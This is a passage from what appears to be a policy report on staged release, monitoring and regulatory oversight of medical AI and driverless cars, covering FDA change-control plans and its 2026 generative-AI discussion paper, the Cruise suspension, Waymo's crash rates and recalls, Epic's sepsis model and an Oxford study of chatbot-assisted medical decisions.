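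For example, the change plan for a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays could allow the maker to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine, provided that the new version passes a test on images that were not used to develop it. The plan could not cover reading children's X-rays, because that would change which patients the device is for. The maker would have to submit a new application with evidence from children.

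The change plan has to compare each update with the version that FDA cleared. If it instead lets each update lose up to 2 points of sensitivity compared with the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 94% to 84% without breaking the rule. The test set also has to be large enough to detect a 2-point loss. With 400 collapsed lungs, the margin of error around 94% is 2.3 points, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 2,200.

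Repeated attempts are another weakness. If a maker tests 20 retrained versions that all fall short, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A plan should therefore limit how many attempts a maker gets on one test set, or require fresh images for the final test.

FDA's permission for a change doesn't oblige a hospital to adopt it. Even a change within the plan gives the ward a new version, so the safety case should be reopened. Plans also don't easily cover changes made by someone other than the product's maker. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) raises this problem for products built on another company's model.

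Congress may loosen the rules further. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Comments on the draft closed on 1 December 2026.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes large language models. No device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way, MedTech Dive reports. FDA stresses on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal rules may be years away. For earlier kinds of AI, Covington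 notes, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and by the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four grades of independence: the software informs, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. Utah's draft law uses a similar scale. To illustrate the second criterion, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts software that gives a risk score for a future heart problem with software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department.

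A product's place on this grid can shift during use. A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. The same output may also be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because the less expert user is less able to spot an error.

The evaluation method borrows from the way doctors qualify, with training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. No test can cover every question that people might type into a language model, so FDA is considering a two-part test of "competency". The first part is benchmarking on well-defined, reusable tests. According to the law firm WSGR, these cover whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour, can do its task, and can still do it across the conditions it will be used in. Devices that plan and carry out several steps by themselves would face extra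 tests. The maker has to test the finished product, because instructions, stored documents and screen design all affect what the underlying model does.

The second part, clinical confirmation, checks the device in real or realistic conditions. Lenz names five methods, which differ in what they can miss:

| Method | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes old patient records | Faults in live data feeds; users' reactions |
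| Shadow deployment | The hospital runs a silent trial | Users' reactions |
| Standardised patient interactions | The device deals with scripted patients | The variety of real patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge the outputs | Whether patients benefit |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow real use from the start | Rare harms |

FDA would not require a prospective study in every case, so a silent trial could become part of the evidence that gets a device onto the market. That would be useful, since a silent trial caught the SickKids failure. But it would not be enough for software that directs people to act, and FDA itself suggests that it may sometimes be right to test the clinician and the software together.

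Comparing software with a doctor also has limits. A supplier can replace a model overnight after it has passed an examination, which can't happen with a doctor. Doctors also make their mistakes separately, but if a thousand clinics use the same model and it misjudges one kind of chest pain, it will probably do so in all of them in the same week.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

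The most disputed idea in the paper, which FDA raises as a question, is to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release if the maker commits to stronger monitoring afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring that the agency has in mind: rerunning the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real questions and answers, and checking for drift in patients, data or model with analyses chosen beforehand.

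Rerunning benchmarks, reviewing real samples and checking for drift catch different problems. Rerunning a benchmark can show that the model has changed, but not that the patients have. A phone triage chatbot could get the same score every quarter while a new infection spreads that is missing from its test. Reviews of real samples or drift checks could reveal this. A scheme that relied on rerunning benchmarks would have the same weakness after release that static benchmarks have before it.

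*GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says that more than 500 comments had arrived, with widely differing advice. The comments divide roughly by who would have to do the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

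The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, raises the most detailed business objections in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device makers, model developers and health systems. It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. Otherwise, two makers could describe similar devices slightly differently and face very different requirements. Companies would then design around the boundaries of the grid instead of around the risk.

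The Chamber also rejects "competency" as a label, because it suggests a general ability that no test has shown. It prefers evidence about defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The objection is strong, and it points towards more testing, since a maker who can't claim general competence has to prove each task separately. The Chamber asks FDA for examples of when results from shadow deployment would be reliable enough to support a review. Lenz raises the more basic problem that FDA hasn't explained how a maker should specify what a device with open-ended outputs ought to do, and without that specification nobody can set a pass mark.

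The argument about monitoring began in 2025, when FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups said that reporting was the makers' job, and device companies opposed new universal requirements, MedTech Dive reports. Industry groups consider the present system sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association disagrees. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* notes that FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model that slowly becomes less accurate fits none of these until it hurts someone. The association suggests adding a category for software instability and requiring more monitoring from makers of riskier devices.

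In testimony about AI devices for mental health, the consumer group Public Citizen raises a different objection, which implies that no amount of monitoring can replace a trial. It calls for randomised studies large enough to give a clear answer and wants FDA to treat such devices as the highest-risk class by default.

### Who can stop a system in Europe, Britain and elsewhere

In the European Union, most of the current controls come from the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. All but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it earlier.

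The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes much medical AI. The maker has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the maker described in the first assessment doesn't count as substantial. This rule closely resembles the American change control plan. These duties don't yet apply to AI inside medical devices, which comes last in the Act's timetable.

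Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also requires makers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. It runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works out with makers of AI devices what evidence a new kind of product needs. Taking part does not give a maker approval. The programme helps with continuing certification because regulators can find out which monitoring methods work before writing them into rules.

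Private bodies already certify other parts of a hospital's work, and they can certify its use of AI too. A voluntary certificate could cover matters that device regulators barely address, such as whether the hospital keeps an inventory of its AI tools, audits them and can switch them off. The American Medical Association has published a non-binding framework along these lines for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes it as saying that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". But hospitals that neglect these safeguards are the least likely to apply for a voluntary certificate.

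The powers of these bodies differ sharply:

| Body | Can demand new evidence | Can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, for its own wards | Yes, for its own wards and at once |
| FDA | When a change falls outside the authorised plan | By ordering a recall if the device is likely to cause serious harm or death |
| EU notified body | After a substantial change and at renewal | By suspending or withdrawing the certificate |
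| EU national authority or MHRA | When it suspects that a device is unsafe | By ordering the maker to withdraw it |
| Private certifier | As a condition of its certificate | No, it can only withdraw the certificate |

Only the hospital can easily return a system to silent running or to a smaller group of users. An FDA clearance normally opens the whole American market at once, and a recall is a drastic response to a model that has become slightly worse. Regulators have few stages between the two. Utah created stages for its prescription pilot by writing them into a contract.

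### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

Rare harms usually have to be detected after release because, as at Penda, a trial large enough to detect them is rarely feasible, especially for a maker that hasn't sold anything yet. A regulator who insisted on such a trial would keep useful tools from patients whose alternative may be a long wait or no care at all. FDA raises this point when it asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with delayed specialist review or with no treatment.

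For commoner harms, the answer depends on how many patients use the system while the evidence is coming in. Suppose that a device raises the rate of some harm by *r*, that *v* patients use it each day, that doctors recognise the harm *d* days later and that the monitoring chart needs *n* cases to raise the alarm. By the time it does, the number of extra patients harmed is about

$$r \times (v \times d + n)$$

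In the monitoring example, the chart needed about 290 cases to detect a rise in harm from 2% to 4%. Suppose the harm takes 30 days to show. If the maker releases the device everywhere and 1,000 patients use it daily, about 600 extra patients are harmed before the alarm. If a first stage limits use to 50 patients a day, about 36 are. The monitoring is the same in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from patients treated during the 30-day wait, so more sensitive statistics would barely help in the full release.

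The trade FDA describes is reasonable only if it includes a limit on use. Without that limit, more monitoring mostly makes the count of injuries more accurate. The trade is easiest to defend when the software's mistakes show within days and a clinician reviews its output. Software that acts alone on conditions that take months to develop is the hardest case, and its maker should have to show a benefit first.

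Monitoring is also worse than a trial for answering some questions. Once everyone uses a system, there is no comparison group, so if nobody measured its benefit before release, the hospital may never be able to measure it.

FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the maker completes a confirmatory trial afterwards. Many of those trials ran late while the drugs stayed on sale, and in 2022 Congress let the agency require that the trial be under way before approval. In Lenz's experience, FDA's device centre has been reluctant to approve devices on similar terms, although its own guidance already permits it. If it starts doing so for generative AI, it will need to be able to act when the promised monitoring doesn't arrive. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas about monitoring may require new legal powers.

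### Who pays for the monitoring

A rough calculation shows why hospitals and makers each want the other to do the checking. If a doctor spends 10 minutes checking one output against the patient's record, and a hospital checks 300 outputs per tool every three months, each tool takes 200 hours a year. A hospital with 20 tools would need 4,000 hours, more than two full-time doctors who would otherwise be seeing patients, and a small rural hospital can't spare them.

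A maker with 100 customers could check 300 outputs in total by taking three from each hospital. This takes far less work and gives a good estimate of the average. But the maker would learn almost nothing about a problem at a single site, like the late alerts at the invented Hospital B. The maker also lacks the outcomes, which are in the hospitals' records.

A workable division would have makers pay for the expert review of pooled samples, which is the expensive part, since they profit from each sale and can spread the cost. Hospitals would track the cheap local indicators, such as late alerts and version codes, and supply the outcome data. Makers would probably pass part of the cost on to hospitals through the price, but a small hospital would then pay in proportion to its use instead of building its own monitoring team.

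Whoever pays for the review should not also employ the reviewers, as Doctronic did in Utah. FDA's paper envisions using independent clinicians, and WSGR reports that the agency is asking whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets and run parts of the assessment. Public Citizen wants Congress to fund FDA's reviewers directly, because it worries that fees from the companies under review may make the agency too friendly to them.

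A clearance without an end date gives the maker little reason to keep paying for monitoring after the sale, because the device stays on the market either way. If the clearance lapsed on a fixed date unless the maker filed the monitoring results, as a European certificate lapses without renewal, a maker that didn't file would lose its sales without FDA having to prove harm first.

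## Driverless cars: staged permits, suspensions and recalls

The FDA has few steps between clearing a medical device and recalling it. California has added intermediate steps for driverless cars. Its permit orders, together with federal crash reports and recall filings, probably make the rollout of these cars the best-documented staged release outside medicine.

### Three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for three successive steps: testing with a safety driver at the wheel, testing without one, and opening the service to the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that require a company to drive 50,000 test miles before each move to the next step, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The rules also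 require a safety case for the hardware, the software and the way the company runs the service. The department spent a year on the rules, with three rounds of public comment, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

Few companies obtain all three permits. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver. Only one or two currently hold a permit for public service.

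A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules do not change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo drive in a larger part of the state, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego, CBS News reported.

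The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather, so the agency can limit a service without closing it. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order cars to leave an area within two minutes. The most contested change allows heavy driverless trucks on the roads. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, are suing to repeal the truck rules, arguing that the DMV failed to study the consequences properly.

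### Why release has to come before proof

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that people drove. If a driverless car were exactly that deadly, the chance of no death in *m* miles would be about $e^{-1.09 \times 10^{-8} \times m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, a company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

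This calculation applies the rule of three to miles instead of patients, and a 2016 RAND Corporation report made the result, about 275 million miles without a death, well known. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A car that killed half as often as human drivers would still probably fail the test, because the chance of at least one death in those miles is nearly four in five. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

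California requires far fewer miles, only 50,000. A car 100 times as deadly as human drivers would complete them without a death 95% of the time. Those miles can show that the car copes with ordinary traffic and that the company can run a test programme, but they provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

A company can collect 275 million miles only by carrying the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, collecting the miles takes more than two and a half years, and the software changes many times in that period. Waymo's fleet began using one release widely in mid-September 2025, and the company started to replace it only about seven weeks, or some 14 million miles, later. The total therefore covers a series of versions, and there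 is always the least evidence for the newest one.

### Cruise: a step backwards that came late

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and drove off. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that the car ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over with the person still underneath, dragging them about 20 feet.

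California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the public-service permit gives the official account of the crash. The companion *Order of Suspension* for driverless testing reports that, at a meeting on 3 October, Cruise did not tell the department that the car had tried to pull over after first stopping. This second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and got the full video ten days after the meeting.

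The California DMV's suspension of Cruise took effect at once and, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), had no set end date. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage of the permit process. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The earlier failures were that the regulator relied on the company for the evidence it needed to judge the company, and that driverless cars stayed on the streets for 22 days after the crash. Testing with a driver could hardly have exposed the fault, because a person at the wheel would have kept the car still after hitting someone. Only simulation or driverless use could show what the car would do next.

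Two regulators also shared the decision to widen the service. The utilities commission had lifted the main limits on paid rides in August 2023, less than two months before the crash. San Francisco had asked it to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Requiring the service to meet stated criteria before it expanded might not have prevented this crash, but it would have limited how many cars had the same fault.

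### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo now has far more driverless miles than Cruise ever did. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo publishes a comparison with people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
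| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Serious crashes are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Given how often human drivers have serious crashes, 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's data come from reports that federal rules require for even minor contact, and the human data come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only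 Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presented an earlier version at 56.7 million miles.

That correction is an estimate. Even without it, the human injury rate is about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's is 74% lower. The choice of area matters more. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco (0.67 against 6.71) and 65% lower in Los Angeles (0.86 against 2.49). Much of that difference comes from the human rates, since Waymo's own rates are similar in the two cities.

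Waymo does the analysis itself, though it publishes the data for others to check. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The count of serious crashes can leave out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained the police report. Five missing cases would lower the reduction from 95% to about 86%, which is still large. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo concedes that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

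The total is close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's table combines deaths and serious injuries, and the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the streets in the comparison. The rates Waymo uses for human drivers exclude freeways, so they can't show whether its cars are safe there.

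Total harm can rise even while the crash rate falls. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per mile is falling. Crash counts also don't show whether a car drove carefully enough. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car should have driven more cautiously at drop-off time.

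### UL 4600 and its indicators

The best-known guide to writing a safety case for a driverless car is UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. It lists what the case has to cover, including risk analysis, testing, the quality of the data and tools, and maintenance. UL says the standard doesn't set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could follow it faithfully and release cars with very different risks, so someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set a required level of safety for automated trucks that cross state lines. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, makers would need a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system.

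UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators, which were later adopted in dynamic safety cases. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) argues that companies use the term too loosely. For example, how smoothly a car takes a corner is a measure of comfort, and it becomes a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

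Some indicators measure harm after the event, such as collisions. Others give earlier warning, such as how often one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. Slides by Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of the standard, list more early indicators, including how often a car comes too close to pedestrians, how often several sensors fail together, and how many faults inspectors find in maintenance (Koopman, 2021). Joint sensor failures matter because a company may argue that a second sensor will catch what the first one misses. That argument fails if both sensors tend to fail in the same fog, even if no one has yet been hurt.

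For school buses, the claim might be that a car stays still while a bus has its stop arm out, and the indicator would count each time a car moved too early. Waymo's crash rates don't reflect this fault, because none of the cars that made the mistake hit anyone.

### What the recalls found

A recall of driverless-car software is mostly a legal filing. Waymo owns its whole fleet and sends the cars new software, so they don't need to go to a garage. Its filings give the dates when each fault was found and repaired.

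NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problem of this kind. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With both in place, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Testing before release did not catch this interaction.

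Field monitoring recorded the first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, a company committee ordered a repair on 30 October, and the new software reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations by then. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it believed the update had made the cars safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

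Driverless cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The repair had dealt with one cause of the hazard, but the remote assistant's mistake was another.

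In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported violations happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Its sensors had worked, but its rule for responding to the water was wrong for faster roads. Waymo restricted driving that day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the recall on 6 May.

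Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways because they failed to recognise the closures or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered work zones. Waymo limited freeway driving, made changes and lifted the limits. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company restricted freeway driving the next day, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

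The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in other states.

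On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no repair yet. The other follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, dates the collision to 8 May.

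| Fault | First known case | Limit on driving | New software in every car | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off beside a school bus | 22 September 2025 | None recorded | 17 November 2025 | Most reported violations came later |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Not ready on 6 May 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Entering freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | In April, then again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
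| Moving off after an officer's stop signal | 8 May 2026 | None recorded | 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

According to AutoSpies, Waymo took about two weeks each to send out the school bus and work-zone repairs, but about seven for the repair on officers' signals. For the school bus and work-zone faults, Waymo took longer to recognise the pattern and prepare a repair than to send it out. The repeated incidents suggest that the company was too quick to conclude that a repair had worked. The same-day limits after the flood are the better model. A similar limit around school buses would have meant losing a few hours of service on school days.

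In June, Waymo returned to the freeways once its own committees were satisfied, but now the DMV has to be satisfied first. The DMV will need a long trial to judge whether a repair works. AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or about three every two weeks. If a repair prevented only two thirds of such incidents, the cars would still have about a 13% chance of completing four weeks of normal freeway service without one.

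### What hospitals would need

A driverless car records what its sensors detect and what it does, and federal rules require the company to report crashes. Many hospitals don't keep comparable logs for their AI tools, and when a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, there may be no sign that software was involved. Even a complete recording doesn't ensure full disclosure, since Cruise had one and showed the regulator only part of it. Outsiders could check Waymo's behaviour because Austin's buses carry cameras. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is a reviewer, employed by neither the supplier nor the ward, who reads randomly chosen records.

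Waymo can also repair its whole fleet with one update. A hospital software supplier can send out an update just as easily, but each hospital then has to check it on its own wards. However, cars that run the same software can also make the same kind of mistake, as seven did on one day in May.

The biggest difference from medicine is how soon anyone notices the harm. A collision is obvious at once, but some cancers took months to diagnose after English radiologists had reported the X-rays as normal. When harm is noticed immediately, the number of people injured before an alarm depends on how many miles it takes to detect the problem, and hardly at all on how many cars are on the road. A car company can therefore expand its service faster than a hospital for the same risk, provided that the harm is a crash. Passing a stopped school bus is more like a missed diagnosis, because usually nothing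 happens to reveal the error.

Police records also give the car companies a human crash rate to compare themselves with, whereas few hospitals know how often their own doctors miss a collapsed lung. A hospital can instead run a randomised comparison like Penda's, but Waymo has to infer its effect on crashes from records of other people's driving.

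## Do these processes find harms that benchmarks miss?

Silent trials, limited rollouts and monitoring take time and money, so a hospital needs some reason to think they reveal harms that a benchmark would miss. An example of a system that passed its tests and then failed is not quite enough, because the benchmark may have been poor, and a better one usually costs far less than a silent trial. To judge a case, a reader has to know what the earlier test showed, what the later stage showed, whether a better fixed test could have shown the same thing, and how similar systems fared without staged release.

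### Epic's sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's hospital records software, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and sets off an alert when the score is high. About 170 hospitals and other providers adopted it from 2017 onwards, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. It didn't need an FDA review, and no formal system monitored it across sites. Epic had reported a respectable AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

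Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the abstract, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in most of those the doctors had given timely antibiotics anyway. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to investigate 38 flagged stays to find one such patient. The systematic review pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not unusual.

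Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The model's use of antibiotics as an input is another likely cause. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, so a test that includes scores from after that moment gives the model credit for repeating the doctor's suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

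A better fixed test could therefore have exposed the fault. The Michigan study was itself a fixed test, run on old records with a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals could have run it before the first alert, without a silent trial. The SickKids kidney model lost even more accuracy, but its silent trial revealed the drop before any clinician saw the output. The sepsis model, by contrast, was already in use at many hospitals when Michigan published its result in June 2021. The two systems have little else in common, but in both cases the number of patients exposed depended on the timing of the test.

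The commentary contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a prospective study at several sites, sepsis patients received antibiotics sooner with TREWS and fewer died. At one large health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. But TREWS also had different training data, a different prediction target and more institutional support, so the comparison can't show how much the early work with clinicians contributed.

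### What Covid did to the alerts

No test from 2019 could have included Covid patients. Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Across all 24 hospitals, alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

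The weekly figures allow a rough test of the output monitoring described earlier. In each of the eight weeks before the first Covid case, the model flagged 9 or 10% of patients a day. In the weeks after it, the share was 11%, 15%, 21% and 23%. On these pooled figures, a hospital with a limit of 12% would have been alerted in the third week of the outbreak, slightly before Michigan's pause. The nurses were therefore nearly as quick as a chart would have been, at least with a change this large, but a hospital that didn't listen to its nurses would have needed the chart.

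Nobody knows whether the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They point out that the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The harm they could document was extra work for staff during the first wave of a pandemic.

### When the developer's figure held up

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the study could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version had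 given 0.83 to 0.86. With a sounder method, the developer's tests predicted the result in live use fairly well.

Live use still showed two problems that the AUROC did not. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied its threshold from another site could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Epic also advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

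Even at these thresholds, only 13 to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Detecting a fault does little good if a hospital has no process that requires it to act on published evidence.

### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

The clearest case of a harm that fixed tests failed to predict comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios included a bleed around the brain, gallstones and a common cold. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The study randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama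 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without a chatbot.

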